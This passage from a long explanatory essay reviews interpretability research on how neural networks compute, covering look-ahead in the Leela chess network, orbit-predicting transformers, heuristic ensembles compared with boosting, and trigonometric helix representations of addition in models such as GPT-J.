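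Othello-GPT's top choice is an illegal move in about 0.01 per cent of cases, whereas a simple Othello program would never make one. The July team suggested that the errors might come from rare positions where the rules work badly, but had not yet tested this.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found better evidence for an organized procedure. They studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate program that searches possible continuations. They removed the search program and examined the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chooses a move in one forward pass. Unlike Othello-GPT, it receives the current board as input, with one token position for each square.

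A chess network could play well by recognizing familiar patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. To find positions where pattern recognition would not be enough, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move. They kept the puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though the rook gets there only on the third move, counting both players' moves.

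The team tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's, then patched in the activations from the changed position, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the first move's target and the changed square, the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

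They then looked for how this information moves through the network. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from the third move's target to the first move's target. Blocking that connection lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. In tests on puzzles with longer solutions, stopping the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third move's target lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe identified the third move's target with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

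These results are difficult to explain with a separate rule for each tactical pattern, because the same heads connect different squares in different puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues did not work out the procedure Leela uses, and they tested only one line of play per puzzle. They also chose positions likely to require look-ahead. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. Leela might therefore rely on heuristics in ordinary positions and look ahead only in some tactical ones.

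*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to information up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that Leela considers several possible lines. The behaviour varied strongly with the position, which also makes it less likely that Leela uses a single procedure for all positions. Jenner and colleagues point to two studies from the same period that found look-ahead outside chess, in recurrent networks playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

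Leela does not always play the right move, even when look-ahead finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. The researchers repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The same connection in layer 12 mattered, and probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. So look-ahead appeared to be working, but something later in the network outweighed it.

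About 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of them Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected a learned preference for safe play. They adjusted the running state at layer 13 to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent.

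This supports their explanation, but the adjusted network also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that it had previously got right. Many puzzles reward sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive could help for other reasons. Still, the result makes it harder to classify the whole network by one mechanism, because part of Leela can carry out an organized calculation whose output is only one of several contributions to the choice of move.

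### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a network had learned by testing how it adapts to a new task, rather than by examining its internal parts. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets, and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

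Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits accurately, by treating them as ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with a law that applies to many other problems. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues developed an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume when it has few examples. The probe trains copies of a network a little further on small new tasks and compares their predictions on new inputs. Each task depends only on the true state of the system, which for orbits is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

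The researchers made 100 tasks with 100 examples each. If the transformer had organized its knowledge around the true state, its copies should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. But their predictions often differed for very similar states and were often similar for very different ones.

In a more direct test, the team trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system. They gave it 1 per cent of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits data, to find the law implied by its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search instead found a different formula for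 each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it had task-specific heuristics instead of one universal law.

The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. The samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and the predictions came from the same network. The formulas could differ simply because no short formula describes the network's predictions well, so the search fits chance features of each sample. The comparison was also not entirely equal. A simple model given the true state did recover Newton's law, but that state includes the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from a small planet's orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by adding two known forces from each test system to the training data.

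They also applied the probe to Othello, using their own 12-layer transformer. Here each task gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, and two measures described how the copies generalized:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

In these formulas *x* and *x′* are two sequences of moves, φ gives the resulting board, and *m̂* is the prediction of a copy after its extra training. R-IB is high if sequences that lead to the same board get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if sequences that lead to different boards get different ones. The reported scores are rescaled versions, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model. Vafa and colleagues compared a transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves with one that started from random weights.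 They also trained both on three ordinary questions about the board:

| Test | Random start | After learning Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| D-IB | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning Othello moves did not improve the transformer's results on the two bias measures, although the trained model's top choice was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. The training clearly helped with all three questions, whose answers depend on the whole board or large parts of it, so the network must have learned something about the board that carries over to new tasks.

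Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network groups boards by which next moves they allow. D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. In a related test, another type of network often reconstructed boards with errors but still got the set of legal moves right. These results fit well with neurons that detect only the patterns needed for a legal move. They don't show that the network lacks an algorithm, since an algorithm could also compute just enough of the board to find the legal moves.

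In *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply on the orbit experiments, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, which started training as a random vector. The network therefore had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues probed its token embeddings and found only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86, in which a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

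The reply then used a simpler setting with one planet, a star of fixed mass and ordinary numerical coordinates. The researchers added noise to the inputs during training so that small prediction errors would not build up. When the transformer received 100 past positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal state more accurately (R² of about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). With only two past positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The transformer with the longer history made better predictions, so choosing a model by accuracy alone would not have led to the Newtonian one.

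Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so they did not show that the Newtonian version would do better on new tasks. They also did not show that the network uses the information their probes detect. With only two positions and a star of fixed mass, predicting the next position requires something close to the planet's acceleration, which makes the force easy to find.

But the reply offers an alternative to the heuristics that Vafa and colleagues inferred. A network could fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and extend it, using one procedure that works the same way for every orbit. Such a network would fail a test of Newtonian forces without being a heuristic ensemble. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) makes the related point that even an endless, exact recording of one motion may fit two different laws of force. The simulated solar systems contained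 many different orbits, which makes that confusion less likely, but the network still did not need to calculate forces to predict positions.

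## The case for a third kind of solution

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that a heuristic ensemble lies somewhere between an algorithm and memorization. The case for calling it a third kind of solution is that it shares one property with algorithms and another with lookup tables, unlike a mixture of the two, such as a program that calculates most sums and looks up the rest. Each of its rules helps with many inputs, as the steps of an algorithm do. But the rules need no particular order, and the others still work if any one is removed, as with the entries in a table.

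### A vote for 158

Suppose a model answers "226 − 68 =" with just three rules. One gives a vote to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and the third to every number that ends in 8.

| Number | 150 to 180 | 140 to 160 | Ends in 8 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 148 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 168, 178 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 150 to 157, 159, 160 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
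| Any other number | | | | 0 or 1 |

A rule can work with only part of the information about the operands. A number in the 220s minus a number in the 60s always lies between 151 and 169, so the model can apply the first rule without using the last digits. The rule about the final 8 needs only the last digits.

Without the last-digit rule, all eleven numbers from 150 to 160 tie. Without the rule for 150 to 180, 158 ties with 148, and without the rule for 140 to 160, it ties with 168 and 178. In each case, the right answer only ties for first. A fourth rule that votes for numbers with a remainder of 4 when divided by 11 can prevent this. 158 then has four votes, and no other number has more than two. After removing any one rule, 158 still wins by three votes to two. Removing two rules brings back a tie.

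Column subtraction does not tolerate a missing step, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Since 8 is larger than 6, the units column has to borrow, and nobody can fill in the tens column without knowing that. In the vote, no rule uses another rule's result, and the order of counting doesn't change the total. The knockout experiments are consistent with this, since Llama3-8B still answered about two-thirds of the affected sums correctly after losing a rule that applied to them.

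However, the comparison holds only for the last stage of the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues use "unordered" to describe how the heuristics in the middle and later layers combine. Those heuristics depend on a few attention heads and on the first layer, where about 1 per cent of the neurons are enough. If the head that copies 68 failed, every heuristic that uses the second number would fail too. The model's stages therefore run in a fixed order, and only the voting within the last stage is unordered.

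### Table entries and rules

Among the subtractions with numbers up to 300, 143 have the answer 158. A lookup table needs a separate entry for each of them. The three toy rules cover them all, and each rule also applies to at least 3,000 other subtractions. A model that had learned the rules from some of these subtractions could answer the rest without having seen them. The arithmetic experiments did not test whether a model does this, because they did not separate problems that occurred in the training text from those that did not.

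The number of neurons is also evidence against a simple table. For addition, 500,500 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 have a sum of at most 999. Nikankin and colleagues found that 3,200 neurons in the later layers were enough for high faithfulness. If each neuron stored the answer to one pair, these neurons would cover fewer than one pair in 150.

This comparison is loose, partly because the tests used only operands up to 300, which gives 90,601 additions, or about 28 for each neuron. The 3,200 neurons also rely on processing in earlier layers, so they are not the whole mechanism. Many of their rules have gaps, and the full model gets 3 per cent of the additions wrong, whereas a complete table would make no errors.

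A neuron is also much larger than a table entry. In Llama3-8B, each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector of 4,096 numbers each, so 3,200 neurons contain about 39 million parameters, which is more than enough to store half a million answers. The number of neurons therefore rules out a table with one neuron per sum, but not a store in which many neurons jointly hold many answers.

### How weak rules make a strong one

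A collection of unreliable rules can give reliable answers. Machine learning has a precise model of how this can happen in boosting, a family of methods that combine weak prediction rules into an accurate one. *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) gives the example of a spam filter. It is hard to find a single rule that identifies all junk email, but it is easy to think of rules such as "if the message contains 'buy now', it is spam". This rule misses a lot of spam but does better than guessing.

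In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether any learner that does slightly better than guessing can be turned into an arbitrarily accurate one. Running the learner many times and taking a majority vote is not enough, because it may return much the same rule each time, and the vote then repeats that rule's errors. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the conversion is possible if the examples change between runs.

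His method learns the first rule from ordinary examples. It learns the second from a selection on which the first rule is right only half the time, so the second has to pick up something that the first one missed. The third rule comes from examples on which the first two disagree, and then all three vote. If each rule is wrong on at most a share α of its own examples, the share of ordinary examples that the vote gets wrong is at most

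$$g(\alpha) = 3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$$

When α is 40 per cent, the error falls only slightly, to 35.2 per cent. But one can repeat the construction with three such votes in place of the three rules. Six levels of this, using up to 729 weak rules, reduce the error to about 0.24 per cent.

Three rules with independent errors would follow the same formula, because their vote fails only when at least two are wrong. Schapire gets this result without assuming independence, by training each new rule on cases that the earlier ones handle badly. That makes boosting a useful model for the arithmetic rules, whose independence Nikankin and colleagues assume rather than demonstrate.

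AdaBoost, a method that Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, comes closer to the way a layer of neurons works. It adds one rule at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong. Its final answer is the sign of a weighted sum:

$$H(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, h_t(x)\right)$$

Here *hₜ*(*x*) is the vote of rule *t*, either +1 or −1, and *wₜ* is its weight, which is larger for more accurate rules. If every rule is right on at least 55 per cent of its weighted examples, the sum of *T* rules misclassifies at most a fraction *e*^(−0.005*T*) of the training examples, which is less than 1 per cent for 1,000 rules.

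In some experiments, AdaBoost kept improving on new examples long after it had stopped making errors on the training examples. Schapire links this to the margin, which measures how clearly the right answer wins the vote among the ensemble's rules. Adding rules can widen the margin even when the answers no longer change. So an ensemble can grow very large without becoming a store of its training examples. However, Schapire calls the numerical bounds from this theory rather weak.

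Boosting can provably combine weak rules into a very accurate vote, but a language model doesn't obviously meet the conditions of the proof. The proof requires a learner that can find a better-than-chance rule for any weighting of the examples, and the arithmetic experiments don't show that this condition holds. Training also adjusts all of a transformer's neurons together instead of adding them one by one. Later neurons use the output of earlier ones, whereas boosted rules stay separate until the final sum.

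A boosted rule also usually makes a complete prediction, such as spam or not spam, whereas "between 150 and 180" leaves 31 possible answers, and a guess among them would be right about 3 per cent of the time. The simplest extension of AdaBoost to more than two answers fails if the rules cannot reach 50 per cent accuracy on the hard examples. Other versions break the task into comparisons, such as whether the answer is 158 or 258. The range rule rules out 258 but doesn't help to choose between 158 and 157, which the last-digit rule can tell apart. These versions are a better match for a language model, where the answer also depends on differences between logits.

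### Are heuristics all there is?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, extends the idea from arithmetic to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that the network has learned from its training data. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The essay's title claims that a bag of heuristics is "all there is", by which the author means that this is a useful model of how networks compute. On this view, networks generalize by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The title also claims that a bag of heuristics is "all you need", which implies that more heuristics, and more ways of combining them, could be enough for human-level AI and beyond. The author is less confident of this second claim.

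These heuristics include much more than range and residue rules. A stored fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, counts as one, and so does a rule that takes dog ears and a dog snout together as evidence of a dog. The thesis also allows for search and planning, provided that heuristics implement them. For example, the author was unsure whether the chess network Leela had learned a general form of look-ahead or only patterns for particular sequences of moves, but expected that its computation could be described as a set of heuristics either way.

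That flexibility is the thesis's biggest weakness, as the author acknowledges. If the number of heuristics is unlimited, one can break down almost any computation into them, so the thesis is compatible with every prediction about how a network will behave. It is easier to refute the narrower claim that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics, of which there might be between a thousand and a million in one forward pass. The arithmetic results are mixed on this point, since researchers labelled between a fifth and nine-tenths of the important neurons in Llama3-8B, depending on which rules they allowed. The author also warns that the evidence is likely to favour heuristics, because researchers can find simple rules more easily than complex structures.

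Some readers of the essay thought that language models have both heuristics and fairly clean algorithms, at least when they write out their steps. They cited a study of how GPT-4 decodes shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are by far the most common in training text, so a model with separate rules for familiar cases should do best on those. GPT-4 did have a peak at 13, but it also did better on small shifts than on large ones, and much better on a shift of 1 than such rules would predict. The readers took this as evidence of a general procedure that goes wrong more often when it needs more steps.

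The essay's author replied that the model might have a rule for each letter, such as *a* to *b* or *b* to *c*, and a limited ability to apply these rules repeatedly. This would produce the same pattern of errors, and researchers could look for the rules inside the network. The author also conceded that these rules together might meet the readers' definition of an algorithm. By this point, the two sides seem to agree on much of what the model might be doing and to differ over what to call it.

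### A weighted vote is also an algorithm

The same difficulty affects the arithmetic case, because a heuristic ensemble is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. The toy vote is easy to write as a program: for each number from 0 to 999, add up the votes of the rules that it fits, then output the number with the highest total. The program always stops, and it follows the same steps for every sum. Schapire even requires that some efficient algorithm can evaluate the final rule.

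*Paradigms for computation*, an essay on changing ideas about what computers do, describes "algorithm" as a catch-all term for the computations that computers run. According to the essay, the word has the wrong connotations for a computation that is massive, automatically generated, without guarantees and illegible to people. The broad sense also covers looking up an answer in a table, so distinguishing algorithms from lookup tables, or from a third kind of solution, requires a narrower definition.

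Correctness does not separate algorithms from heuristic ensembles. Classically, an algorithm is supposed to solve its problem on every input, and Nikankin and colleagues contrast the model's errors with the robustness of a genuine algorithm. But the set of remainder rules for 7, 11 and 13 never makes an error on results up to 1000, while a child who always borrows incorrectly is still following a procedure. Using different rules for different sums does not set ensembles apart either, because column subtraction also borrows only in some sums.

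A better test is whether one description works for inputs of any length. The instructions for column subtraction fit on a page and apply to numbers with three digits or three hundred. The rule for 150 to 180 doesn't help when the right answer has seven digits, so longer numbers need more rules. Nikankin and colleagues draw a similar distinction between Othello, where heuristics can be enough, and arithmetic, where no heuristic is likely to work for all results.

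This test excludes too much. A trained network is a circuit of fixed size, and *Paradigms for computation* points out that some circuit can solve any problem at a fixed input size, if only by containing a massive lookup table. In Llama3-8B, even a perfectly orderly method for single-token answers would stop at 1000, so the test has to apply to the method's description, not the range the network covers.

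The best reply to the objection is that the vote, though a procedure, is not specific to subtraction. Every transformer adds up contributions and scores the possible next tokens, and with different rules the same voting program would name capital cities. So whatever the model has learned about subtraction must be in its rules and their weights. In column subtraction, by contrast, most of what a child has learned is the procedure of borrowing and working from right to left, and only the small table of single-digit differences resembles a list. Under the test from circuit theory that one reader applied to Othello-GPT, an ensemble is a separate kind of solution if its rules and weights have no description much shorter than the full list.

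Some ensembles would fail this condition and count as algorithms. For example, one sentence can describe more than a hundred rules: "Use every remainder on division by 10 and by 11, and every run of 30 numbers that starts at a multiple of 10." If the model applied them all correctly, their votes would pick out the right answer to any sum up to 999.

The rules in Llama3-8B seem less regular. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to remainders on division by 11, 13 and 15, but none for 12 or 14. The labels can also make the rules look tidier than they are. The team tested only a limited set of evenly spaced ranges, so a neuron that responds when the second number is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200". There may be no neat scheme behind such rules. Training is an automated search for whatever works, and *Paradigms for computation* suggests that some circuits may work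 for reasons that have no concise proof.

Still, the rules may look irregular only because researchers described them as ranges, remainders and digit patterns. A short scheme in other terms, such as angles, might generate nearly all of them along with their weights. In that case the neurons would be parts of an algorithm.

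## The case that the rules are parts of a trigonometric algorithm

Addition can be described briefly in terms of angles, and small networks trained on a simplified kind of addition learn something close to that description. If language models do the same, a neuron that seems to follow the rule "ends in 8" might be part of one procedure that works the same way for every sum. About three months after Nikankin and colleagues posted their paper, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argued for this reading in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, using two of the same models and a close relative of a third.

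### Addition on a clock face

On a twelve-hour clock, seven hours after eight is three, because the count starts again after twelve. This is an example of modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and found that the models convert addition into rotation about a circle. The team worked this out from the weights and activations, and confirmed it by ablating particular frequencies.

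In the experiment described in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), the network trains on 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers and eventually gets the other 70 per cent right, which a lookup table could not do.

The procedure is now known as the Clock algorithm, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out its steps. The network first represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, which places the numbers around a circle like the hours on a clock. It then combines the angles of the two operands, using the identity

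$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it compares the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*. It does all this at several frequencies *wₖ* and adds up the results, so that, apart from the weight each frequency gets,

$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

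With only one frequency, the right answer would score slightly higher than the nearest wrong answers. Suppose a clock has a single hand that moves 30 degrees per hour. For 8 + 7, the correct hour, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 each score 0.87. Another hand that moves 150 degrees per hour also gives 3 a score of 1, but gives 2 and 4 a score of −0.87. Adding the scores from both hands gives 3 a total of 2 and every other hour at most 1.

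The last step of the Clock is therefore a vote, much like the one in a heuristic ensemble. Each frequency supports the right answer and some wrong ones, and the wrong ones differ between frequencies. But a single formula and a handful of frequencies generate all the votes. An ensemble with such a short description counts as an algorithm under the test from the previous section.

### Midpoints and remainders

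The Clock has to multiply one operand's cosine by the other's, which is awkward for a layer that mostly adds. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a variant, the Pizza algorithm, that needs only absolute values. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle. For 7 and 8 on the twelve-hour clock, the midpoint is in the direction of half past seven, and doubling 7.5 gives 15, or 3 o'clock. For 1 and 2, it is in the opposite direction, at half past one, which also doubles to 3. Each answer therefore corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle, and the network only has to determine which pair contains the midpoint.

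Unlike the Clock, this method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 12 and 6, because their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. The network then needs another frequency, at which the numbers are not opposite.

By 2023, networks trained on the same simple task seemed to learn at least two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of a single algorithm. Their account starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which also explains why the remainders after dividing by 7, 11 and 13 were enough to identify any number up to 1000 in the earlier example.

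A neuron can detect such a remainder if its frequency fits the modulus. With a modulus of 66, for example, a neuron whose wave repeats 11 times over the full range responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6. But 67 is prime, so no wave divides it evenly. The neuron then responds most strongly to one number and less strongly to others the further they are from the peak of the wave. A coset here is a set of numbers with the same remainder, so McCracken and colleagues call the numbers that activate the neuron an approximate coset. The network finds the answer where several of these approximate cosets overlap.

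They also proved that a few frequencies are enough if neurons follow cosines. By their formula, five randomly chosen frequencies for a modulus of 59 have a 90 per cent chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of the highest possible score. The number required grows with the logarithm of the modulus. Trained networks with one to four layers matched this, except for the simplest kind, with one hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which used every available frequency.

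This account unifies the earlier ones because it is very general. In a network that fits it, each of many neurons supports a set of answers, and the network outputs the right answer because it is in all the sets. That is close to the definition of an ensemble of residue rules. McCracken and colleagues call it an algorithm because the same template generates every set, whereas someone who studied the neurons one at a time might list hundreds of rules.

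The follow-up *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two published with the Pizza paper, one labelled Clock and one Pizza. In both, the inputs to the neurons at a given frequency formed the same disc, the shape that the Pizza algorithm predicts. The follow-up concludes that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". Later layers can still build a circle, and the logits roughly follow one, so the network does end up with the angle of the sum, and the dispute is over how it computes that angle. All these networks added modulo 59, and the paper acknowledges that its methods apply only to modular addition.

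### Neurons that look like on-off rules

Trained networks can blur the distinction between a cosine, which changes gradually, and a rule such as "ends in 8", which is either true or false. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, a single-author preprint, Swaroop (2026) examined networks with one layer of 256 neurons that had learned addition modulo 97. Their input weights were close to square waves. A typical neuron had almost the same positive weight for about half of the numbers and almost the same negative weight for the rest, switching at regular intervals, so on its own it looks like an on-off rule.

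The neurons nevertheless fitted together as the trigonometric account requires. In nearly every neuron with a clear wave, the phase of the output weights (the position of the wave's peak) equalled the sum of the phases for the two operands. Swaroop then built networks from scratch out of such waves, with square waves for the inputs, cosines for the outputs and random phases. These networks got 7 per cent of the sums right with 16 neurons, 44 per cent with 64, 98 per cent with 256 and practically all of them with 512. A single neuron did not reliably indicate the answer, because its contribution varied by more than three times its average support for the right answer. A few lines of mathematics describe each network as a whole, even though it is a heuristic ensemble at the level of neurons.

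Swaroop also trained networks on data in which 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, and these networks got only 0.4 per cent of new sums right. When Swaroop replaced their weights with ideal waves, keeping each neuron's frequency and phases, accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent. So a network can contain most of an algorithm and still fail at the task. This fits Nanda and colleagues' finding that the general mechanism grows gradually during training and that grokking ends with the removal of memorized answers.

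Whether a set of neurons looks orderly can also depend on how researchers measure it. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method than the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that this apparent mess came from using the wrong mathematical transform. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3: 3² gives 2, 3³ gives 6 and 3⁵ gives 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and 3⁵ gives the right answer, 5. After the researchers reordered the numbers by their exponents, the neurons fell into clear groups by frequency. The irregular rules in language models might also turn out to be regular if researchers found the right way to describe them.

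### Numbers on a helix

Ordinary addition has no modulus, since 95 + 10 is 105, not 5, but periodic patterns appear in language models anyway. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found them in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on arithmetic, and showed that the model's answers depended on them. According to a summary in *Close enough?* (2026), the MLP layers used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers used fast waves for modular arithmetic. This resembles the division between range rules and residue rules, because a slow wave separates small numbers from large ones and a fast wave picks out numbers with a particular remainder.

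Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to describe the whole representation. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent of them right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98.0 per cent. The older models did much better than in the earlier experiments, which used larger numbers and no instructions in the prompt.

A point that moves steadily along a line while also going round in a circle traces a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that a model represents a number *a* with one straight-line component and four circles:

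$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]$$

Here *C* is a matrix, fitted to the data, that places these nine quantities in the running state. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, the circle with period 10 represents the last digit, and the circle with period 100 represents the position within a hundred. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The analysis was somewhat fragile, because the period of 2 stood out for the numbers from 0 to 359 but not when the researchers included 360.

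"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests the helix with activation patching. The test runs GPT-J on one sum and then on another with a different first number. In the second run, the test replaces the state at that number with a reconstruction, made using only the helix, of the state from the first run, and measures how much the logit of the first sum's answer rises. At the best layer, patching in the real state raised the logit by 8.34, and the helix reconstruction raised it by 7.21. The helix's four circles without its straight line raised it by 6.83. Nine directions from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the states vary most, raised it by 6.13, and a fitted polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09.

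Several checks support this result. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but it failed when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers. Removing the helix from the state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state. These results are better evidence than the periodic patterns themselves, which seem to be very common. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found the patterns in all the language models it examined, but only some combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and training method produced the cleanly separated geometry that would make remainders easy to read out.

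The helix did less well on some other tasks:

| Task, for numbers up to 99 | Real state | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of *a* on division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

In division, multiplication and the equation, PCA kept more of the useful information than the helix did, so the state must contain something about numbers that the helix leaves out. The equation is the most surprising case because its answer is *a*, so the model could solve it by copying the number token, without using the number's size or remainders.

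### How GPT-J builds and reads the sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through four stages in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The model represents *a* and *b* as helices at their own positions. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for *a* + *b*, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

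The evidence for the third stage comes from the state at the last position. In some layers, a helix for *a* + *b* with nine components reproduced the effect of this state better than 27 principal components did. This is hard to explain if the model never represents the sum itself. The helix fit the MLPs' output increasingly well from layer 14 to layer 18. Most of those layers' influence also passed through later components, as expected if they prepare a result that later components use. From layer 19 onwards, more of the MLPs' influence went directly to the logits.

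The attention heads mostly fitted the same division of labour. Of the 20 most important, 11 moved the operands' helices to the last position, and five, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, passed the helix of the sum to the logits. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, did some of both and may have helped compute the sum.

The researchers then kept only 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1 per cent, and replaced all the others with their averages. The model still completed 80 per cent of prompts. For each neuron they had kept, they fitted a formula to its input, the value that the activation function transforms. The formula combined waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, plus straight-line terms. When they used the fitted inputs instead of the real ones, the neurons kept about 75 per cent of their performance, which implies that the model completed roughly 60 per cent of prompts.

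This test is demanding because errors in thousands of fits can add up. But each fit has 27 adjustable numbers and can also describe a smooth bump over a range of results, so a good fit doesn't prove that the neuron's wave continues beyond the sums tested. The fits also cover only the neurons' inputs. The neurons' effects on the logits rose and fell regularly too, often with the same period as their inputs, but simple trigonometric functions did not describe them well.

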